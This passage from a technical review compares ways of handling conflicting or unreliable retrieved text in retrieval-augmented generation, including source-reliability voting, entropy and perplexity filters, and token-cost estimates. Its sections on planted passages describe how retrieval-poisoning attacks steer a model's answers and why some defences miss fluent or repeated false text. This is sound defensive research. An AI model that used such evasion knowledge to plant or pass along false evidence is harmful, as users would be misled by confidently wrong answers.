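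The main test used an ambiguous subset of CRAG, a RAG benchmark in which the retrieved text can be contradictory or unreliable. A response counted as a hallucination if it made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The hallucination rate was 68.4% for plain RAG, 45.3% for Corrective RAG (a system that checks retrieval quality and tries to repair it) and 34.8% for EvidentialRAG. The last figure was corrected from the automatic judge's 33.1% using 200 responses graded by people.

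EvidentialRAG abstained 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG. If abstentions contain no false claims, the hallucination rate among the remaining responses was 60% for Corrective RAG and 57% for EvidentialRAG, or 54% without the correction. Much of the reported improvement may therefore come from answering less often. But the factuality score also rose from 38.5 to 47.1, and a run with higher thresholds had fewer abstentions (28.4%) and fewer hallucinations (32.1%). That run described disagreements properly a little less often, which may be why Hossain and colleagues kept the lower thresholds.

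On ordinary CRAG questions the system matched Corrective RAG to within a point. It took 2.1 seconds per question, against 1.2 for plain RAG.

### Looking for support across sources

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence, rather than each passage, as a claim and uses an NLI model to link claims from different passages by support or contradiction. It also searches for evidence against the leading claims. It then scores each claim mainly by how many others support it, and removes claims until the remaining set is as consistent and well supported as it can find.

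To pass the final test, the set of surviving claims must have few enough contradictions and come from enough different websites. If it passes, the generator receives only those claims. Otherwise, the generator receives no retrieved text and answers from what it learned in training.

Eletter and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions with long answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the retrieved passages to contain plausible errors, and each question came with passages that were all clean, half false or all false. The table gives an F1 score based on how many claims in the answer an automatic checker could support. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.6.

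| Passages | GPT-4o-mini, plain RAG | GPT-4o-mini, MIRAGE | Llama 3.1 8B, plain RAG | Llama 3.1 8B, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 |
| Half false | 53.9 | 83.4 | 41.7 | 71.9 |
| All false | 39.9 | 78.0 | 25.1 | 70.3 |

The paper includes the no-retrieval baseline that the filter papers by Song and colleagues lacked. With half the passages false, MIRAGE beat plain RAG by about 30 points with both models, but it beat no retrieval by only 7.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 3.3 with Llama. Most of the gain over plain RAG therefore came from avoiding the harm that retrieval caused. The final test rejected the evidence for about half of the questions in this condition.

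When all the passages were false, MIRAGE rejected the evidence for every question but still scored about two points above the no-retrieval baseline. The difference presumably comes from the prompt's instructions to avoid speculation and state uncertainty, which may also explain part of the gain with mixed passages.

MIRAGE calls the generator only once, but it adds many NLI comparisons and extra searches. To save time, it compares only sentences that share enough words, so it can miss contradictions between sentences that use different words. It tends to reject good evidence when there are few sources.

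*EG-RAG* (Hong, Moon and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar graph but doesn't use it to delete the losing side. The prompt includes the groups of supporting and contradicting sentences, so the model can list more than one answer. With GPT-4o-mini, exact matches rose from 25.7% to 55.5% on a benchmark of contradictory contexts. On RAMDocs, which mixes ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant text, they rose from 22.8% to 28.2%. A system in which one agent per document debates the answer reached 32.4% on RAMDocs, but it needs several rounds of model calls.

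### The track record of a source

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate how often each source is right, which the entropy change can't show. Their system, RA-RAG, answers a set of checking questions separately from each source. It gives the sources equal weight at first and takes a vote on each question. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that agree with the vote, leaving out questions it doesn't cover. The system uses these shares as the basis for new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

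In one example, weighting votes by estimated reliability corrects a wrong answer. The question was when season 8 of the series *Shameless* came back. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three had no answer, so an unweighted vote wrongly picks 2018. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the two sources that gave 2018, and 0.89 for the one that gave 2017. Each source's weight is six (the number of sources) times its reliability, minus one, which gives 2018 a total of 1.48 votes and 2017 a total of 4.34.

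To avoid querying every source, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable ones and stops once it has found four with relevant text. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Estimating the weights takes additional work, which must be repeated whenever the sources change.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimates on real statements. For two politicians whose claims a fact-checking site had rated, the estimated shares of true claims were 0.175 and 0.539, and the actual shares were 0.165 and 0.606. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660 and the actual share was 0.738. The method works less well on specialised topics, where few other sources cover the same facts, and its estimate for a good source would stay too high for some time after someone hacked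 that source.

### When most sources are wrong

Methods that rely on agreement between sources all have trouble when the majority is wrong. RA-RAG's first round is an ordinary vote, so if most sources gave the same false answers to the checking questions, they would win and be rated the most reliable. Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG held up in a test with up to seven mostly false sources out of nine, while simple voting degraded once there were more than four. RA-RAG can withstand a majority of false sources if they often contradict each other or have nothing on a question, but not if they all copy one another.

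MIRAGE has a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passages in its benchmark one by one, which probably produced errors that conflict with one another. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy. An outdated figure copied from site to site would have the same effect, even without an attacker.

In EvidentialRAG, the outcome can depend on the order of the passages. Suppose two passages name Wembley, one names Old Trafford, and each gives 0.8 to its answer as before. If the system combines the two opposing passages first and then adds the second Wembley passage, the undecided share falls to 0.22 and the system answers "Wembley" directly. If it combines the two Wembley passages first, the undecided share ends at 0.47 and the system reports the disagreement. Hossain and colleagues treat all passages as equally reliable, so nothing else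 in the calculation counters the majority.

One advantage of an entropy filter is that it scores each passage alone, so ten copies of a false page get no more support than one. The filter still tends to keep or drop all the copies together.

### Missing comparisons

None of the papers on these alternatives tests an entropy filter. MIRAGE's comparison includes two related systems, FLARE and DRAGIN, which use token uncertainty to decide when to search again. With GPT-4o-mini and half the passages false, FLARE averaged 63.4 and DRAGIN 67.1, above plain RAG's 53.9 but below the 75.9 for no retrieval. These scores are weak evidence about filters, because choosing when to search is a different task from choosing which passages to drop. *Don't Pick a Winner* independently tested TruthfulRAG on labelled conflicts, but only as a whole system, so the effect of TruthfulRAG's entropy rule remains unknown.

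Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, because even the ranking of two methods can change between papers. On ConflictQA, Wang and colleagues found that Self-RAG, a system that critiques its own retrieval, did worse than plain RAG, with an F1 of 36.2 against 37.8. Hossain and colleagues, who used a different generator, retrieval and selection of questions, found it better on the same benchmark, at 51.3 against 44.2. With GPT-4o-mini, FaithfulRAG beat plain RAG by 7.9 points in the TruthfulRAG paper but scored below plain RAG on all three of Hong and colleagues' benchmarks.

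The measures also differ. An abstention lowers an exact-match score but can improve a hallucination rate. An answer with ten claims needs a different scale from a one-word answer. Answer keys also vary in whether they follow the supplied text or the facts.

Wang and colleagues' experiment would be a good place to add the missing test, because it already compares plain RAG, deleting contradictory passages, and a prompt that keeps every passage, all with the same retrieved text. GPT-4o-mini could still write the answers while a local model computed the entropies. The test would also need a run without retrieval and a run that deletes the same number of passages at random.

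## Evidence on use in practice: error rates, planted passages, access and cost

Song and colleagues advise operators who run their filter in a live system to monitor the share of passages that pass the threshold and the distribution of the gains, since a shift in either can mean that the retriever or the collection has changed. But they report no results from a live system. The nearest evidence comes from a test of a system that uses token entropy for another purpose, after the generator has begun to answer.

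### Entropy as an alarm

*Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to decide whether to accept a RAG answer or send the question to a more expensive model that reads the full documents. Llama 4 Maverick starts to answer from the retrieved passages, and the system averages the token entropy over the first 30 tokens. If the average is below 1.2, the user gets that answer. If it is higher, the system discards the answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro answers from the whole collection instead. The team chose this threshold by weighing accuracy against cost on 500 separate questions.

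Entropy and hallucination had a correlation of 0.85 across 2,000 RAG answers to questions about financial regulatory filings. Of the answers with an entropy below 0.6, 94% were grounded in fact, and of those above 1.8, 72% were hallucinated. In 67 of 100 high-entropy failures inspected by hand, the top-ranked passage was related to the question but factually contradictory.

These figures are impressive, but the question set favours token entropy. Olufadewa and colleagues included misleading passages designed to trigger high entropy, so the set probably contains more errors that entropy can detect than ordinary traffic would. The correlation is also hard to reconcile with the other two figures. If each answer counts as either hallucinated or not, and the hallucination rate stays between 6% and 72% at every level of entropy, the correlation for single answers can't exceed about 0.69. The team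 may have used a graded score, or averages over groups of answers, which would remove much of the scatter. The paper does not describe how the answers were graded or give error rates on either side of 1.2, the value the system actually uses.

On two benchmarks of long documents, the system scored 56.9% and 51.4%, compared with 41.2% and 36.8% for plain RAG and 58.4% and 52.1% for the long-context model alone. It sent only 18.2% of questions to that model and cut the cost per question by 70.7%. Its gains over plain RAG average 15.2 points, so if each answer is scored as right or wrong, more than 80% of the questions it sent on must have changed from wrong to right. That would require almost perfect decisions about which questions to send. Yet the long-context model gets only a little over half of all the questions right, and even when entropy was above 1.8, only 72% of the financial answers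 were wrong. Either entropy worked much better on the benchmarks than on the financial questions, or some of the figures are wrong.

### Why an alarm is not a filter

Even if the correlation is as strong as reported, it supports sending hard questions elsewhere but not dropping passages before the model answers. In the stadium example, the generator may split evenly between Old Trafford and Wembley when passages A and B are both in the prompt. The entropy at that token is then 1 bit, so an alarm with a lower threshold would correctly go off. A filter scores the passages separately and gives both the same score, so it would keep both or drop both.

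The correlation is also measured across different questions, whereas a filter has to compare passages for the same question. An obscure question may have high entropy whatever the retriever returns, and this alone would produce a correlation with errors.

The manual check has a similar gap because it covers only high-entropy failures. It suggests that contradictory passages caused many of them, but a filter depends on how often a contradictory passage raises entropy. To estimate that, the team would also have had to inspect the low-entropy failures, where a false passage may have made the generator confident.

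Mistakes also differ in their consequences. If the system passes along a question that the generator had already answered correctly, the operator pays for an unnecessary run but will often still get a right answer. The generator has to answer without a true passage if a filter drops it.

### Perplexity filters and planted passages

An attacker who can add text to a collection, for instance by editing a public wiki, can plant passages that support a false answer to a chosen question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that a few such passages can control the answer, even in a collection of 21 million.

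An early defence was to measure the perplexity of each passage's own text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens in the passage. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A separate language model reads every text in the collection, and the filter flags those with a perplexity above a threshold. An operator needs to do this only once per passage, whereas the entropy change needs a new run for every combination of question and passage.

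Perplexity can help detect text that an attacker has distorted to make it easier to retrieve, because such text often contains odd sequences of words. A false statement in normal prose barely raises it. If a true passage of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and swapping one name lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 21.4. Averaging entropy over a whole answer dilutes the effect of a single token in the same way.

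*PoisonedRAG* found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most planted passages also flagged a large share of the clean ones. It attributed this to the fluency of the planted text, which GPT-4 had written. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper names cl100k_base as the model that produced the scores, and cl100k_base is a tokenizer, which assigns no probabilities. But later tests support the conclusion. In one from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack succeeded every time without a defence and 98% or 100% of the time with a perplexity filter, depending on the threshold.

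In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) repeated the test in October with GPT-2 as the scoring model. They set the threshold so that 99% of a sample of clean passages stayed below it. The Natural Questions passages came from the PoisonedRAG team, and Kumar and Sahaym generated the others from a template.

| Collection | Planted passages missed | Clean passages dropped | Missed if the filter may drop 5% of clean passages |
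|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| Medical | 6.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Financial | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Legal | 55.1% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

The same filter was almost perfect on one collection and useless on two others, so a good result on one collection is weak evidence that a filter will work elsewhere. On Natural Questions (first row), perplexity separated planted passages from clean ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.773, but the filter's threshold caught none of the planted ones. An entropy filter's threshold also needs to be tested directly, since a good AUROC would not show that it works.

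Published detection rates may also be too high because the planted passages in many tests carry an artificial cue unrelated to whether they are false. RAGuard, a filter that compares perplexity within each passage and checks the passage's similarity to the question, missed 19.1% of the planted Natural Questions passages. When Kumar and Sahaym removed only the cue, it missed 76.3%. At least eight of the 21 published defence evaluations they surveyed used passages with the cue.

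Direct checks for contradiction also did badly. A filter that uses an NLI model to find a consistent set of passages missed 93.5% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and dropped 45.8% of the clean ones. With five planted passages and ten candidates per question, the planted ones probably formed the largest consistent group, which is the majority problem described in the previous section.

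### Token-probability detectors

GMTP, a newer detector described in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), looks at a few suspicious tokens instead of averaging over the passage. An attacker has to make a planted passage retrievable, so GMTP finds up to ten tokens that contribute most to the match between passage and question. It hides each one in turn and uses BERT, a small language model, to estimate how probable the original token is in that position. It then averages the five lowest probabilities and drops the passage if the result is less than a tenth of the average for passages known to be relevant.

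With the main retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted passages in tests of three attacks on three question sets. A perplexity filter did equally well on the two attacks that produce unnatural text, but caught only 21% to 62% of the passages from the third, which favours fluent wording. The five lowest token probabilities averaged less than 0.1% in planted passages and between 14% and 34% in other passages, so a threshold could be set well away from both.

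This is a good result, but GMTP has a narrower task than an entropy filter. It detects the traces of optimising a passage for retrieval, which an outdated guideline on vitamin D does not contain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may fail on naturally written text such as false information or biased news, and they did not test it on such text.

An entropy filter measures a passage's effect on the answer rather than its style, so in principle it could catch fluent false text. But an attacker wants the generator to give the false answer confidently, and Song and colleagues concede that "misleading but confident" evidence can reduce uncertainty. They recommend adding checks on source reliability and passage consistency. Without such checks, several planted passages with high gains could fill the budget. TruthfulRAG's rule is no safer, because it keeps a planted passage that contradicts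 the generator's internal knowledge and leaves it uncertain. Neither Song and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their filters on planted passages.

### Useful text lost to filtering

Attacks are rare in most collections, so nearly all the text a defence removes in ordinary use is genuine. If a filter wrongly drops 5% of clean passages and its errors are independent, about 40% of questions with ten clean passages will lose at least one.

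Kim and colleagues found that defences that filter passages can lower accuracy when there is no attack. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B answered 59.5% of the questions correctly with no defence, 56.5% with GMTP and 36.0% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG removes groups of suspiciously similar passages and then combines the remaining text with the model's own knowledge, so some of the loss may come from the second step. Under attack, both defences raised accuracy, from 18.0% with no defence to 60.0% with GMTP and 38.0% with TrustRAG.

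The share of clean passages lost to filtering depends heavily on the collection. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the first step of TrustRAG used the same cut-offs for every collection and dropped 1.4% of the clean medical passages but 66.5% of the clean financial ones, perhaps because financial passages resemble each other more. Song and colleagues tuned their entropy threshold only on Wikipedia text, so operators with another kind of collection would have to measure the loss on their own passages.

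*SeCon-RAG* (NeurIPS 2025) is designed to filter less aggressively than earlier defences, which, according to its abstract, cause an "unnecessary loss of valuable information". It extracts entities, relations and intent from the question and the passages, and uses them together with a clustering step to decide which passages to keep. A second stage looks for contradictions between the question, the candidate answers and the remaining text. Accuracy stayed high when the collection contained no planted passages, and the paper concludes from accuracy alone that the filtering does not overly suppress useful content. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the evaluation reports no false-positive rate, and a generator can often answer a familiar question even after the filter removes a good passage.

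### Which models return log-probabilities

A filter based on token entropy needs the probabilities of several candidate tokens at each step, and many commercial interfaces no longer provide them. For example, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers calling Claude from programs written for OpenAI's models, lists both settings for requesting log-probabilities as ignored. A program that uses these settings gets an ordinary answer with no log-probabilities and no error message.

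OpenAI's support for log-probabilities depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Users in the thread still obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the requests they posted had reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned at least five candidates per token, and GPT-5.4 returned 20 after a period when requests for more than one failed. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got empty lists whenever the answer had to follow a fixed data format, a common requirement in business software.

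The later models make this harder. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 still includes a setting for no reasoning, but the lowest setting on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is "low", and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to that model. If the old restriction still applies, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol returns log-probabilities. It may not apply to the whole GPT-6 family, because *Jev in Medicine* obtained five candidates per token from GPT-6 Sol. An operator would have to test the exact model and retest it after each update.

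The forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* shows Google's Gemini interface rejecting a request for token log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model is several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

Operators can avoid the problem by running open-weight models themselves. Song and colleagues exported 128 candidates per token from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with vLLM, a widely used program for running such models. Operators have the same access with open-weight reasoning models, including to the reasoning tokens.

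The number of candidates also changes how large an entropy drop a threshold represents. Song and colleagues' threshold of 0.05 is a fraction of the maximum entropy. With 128 candidates the maximum is 7 bits, so the threshold is an average drop of 0.35 bits. With 20 candidates it is 0.22 bits, and with five it is 0.12 bits.

An operator could score passages with an open-weight model and let a closed one write the answer. But the entropy change would reflect the scoring model's stored knowledge. Even closely related models can rank the same two pages in opposite orders, as they did for Han and colleagues' question about cell phones. A scoring model from a different company may differ from the closed model even more.

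### Entropy after hidden reasoning

Log-probabilities for the visible answer would be of limited use even if every reasoning model returned them. The chain of reasoning before the answer usually states the conclusion, so the answer mostly repeats it.

Suppose a model reads a passage about the stadium, and its reasoning ends with Old Trafford in 60% of runs and Wembley in 40%. In each run, the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the name it has chosen. The entropy of the visible answer is 0.08 bits, but the uncertainty about which answer the model will give is 0.97 bits. The model resolves almost all of that uncertainty during its reasoning, where the filter can't measure it.

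If the answer has nearly zero entropy both with and without each passage, no passage changes the entropy much. Information Gain Pruning with a threshold of 0.05 and TruthfulRAG with a threshold of 1 bit would then drop every passage.

Running the whole process many times and comparing the final answers, as in semantic entropy, would recover the uncertainty. With ten samples for each scoring run, twenty passages would require 210 runs, each with its own chain of reasoning. Turning reasoning off for the scoring runs takes less computation where the interface allows it, but a passage that increases the model's uncertainty without reasoning may not do so with reasoning.

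### The cost of scoring twenty passages

Information Gain Pruning needs 21 scoring runs for twenty candidates, and each run generates up to 32 tokens. The total in the table is an estimate that uses about 155 tokens per passage, based on Song and colleagues' prompt lengths, and excludes the question and the formatting in the scoring prompts.

| Step | Tokens read | Extra tokens written |
|---|---|---|
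| Plain RAG with five passages | 837 | 0 |
| Filter: 21 scoring runs | about 3,100 | up to 672 |
| Filter: final prompt | 203 | 0 |
| Filter: total | about 3,300 | up to 672 |

The filter shortens the final prompt by 634 tokens but reads about 3,100 to do so, nearly five times as many. The trade-off is probably worse in practice, because the 203-token prompt seems to come from a pool of only five candidates, and a pool of twenty would probably leave more passages above the threshold. APIs also tend to charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

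For a single question, the filter processes at least as many passage tokens as plain RAG at any pool size, if the same model scores the passages and writes the answer. This is because the scoring runs process every candidate once, while plain RAG processes only the candidates that fit the budget. Song and colleagues call the length of the final prompt the dominant cost of generating an answer, but their own figures don't show that the filter saves anything overall. It could do so in a long conversation where the model rereads the passages at every turn. At 634 tokens per turn, the filter would break even after about five turns.

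The delay can be much smaller than the token count would lead one to expect, because the scoring runs are independent. A system with enough spare capacity can do all 21 at once and wait only for the slowest. That delay is still noticeable when the final answer is a three-token name and the scoring run writes 32 tokens. TruthfulRAG also has to build its graph first, and in an independent test it took over 70 times as long as a single prompt.

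Other methods of scoring passages need less computation. Asking the generator whether a passage is relevant also takes one run per candidate, but the generator only has to produce one word. In Song and colleagues' one-passage test, this method ranked passages about as well as the entropy change did. Kumar and Sahaym's perplexity filter took half a second per question on a desktop processor, and the NLI filter took 7.3 seconds.

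Olufadewa and colleagues' alarm needs even less computation, since it uses probabilities that the generator already produces. An operator could combine the two by answering with plain RAG first and running the filter only when the entropy of that answer is high. If the filter ran on 18.2% of questions, the share that their system sent on, the average would be about 1,440 tokens read per question instead of 3,300. But the filter would not run when a false passage had led the generator to a low-entropy answer.
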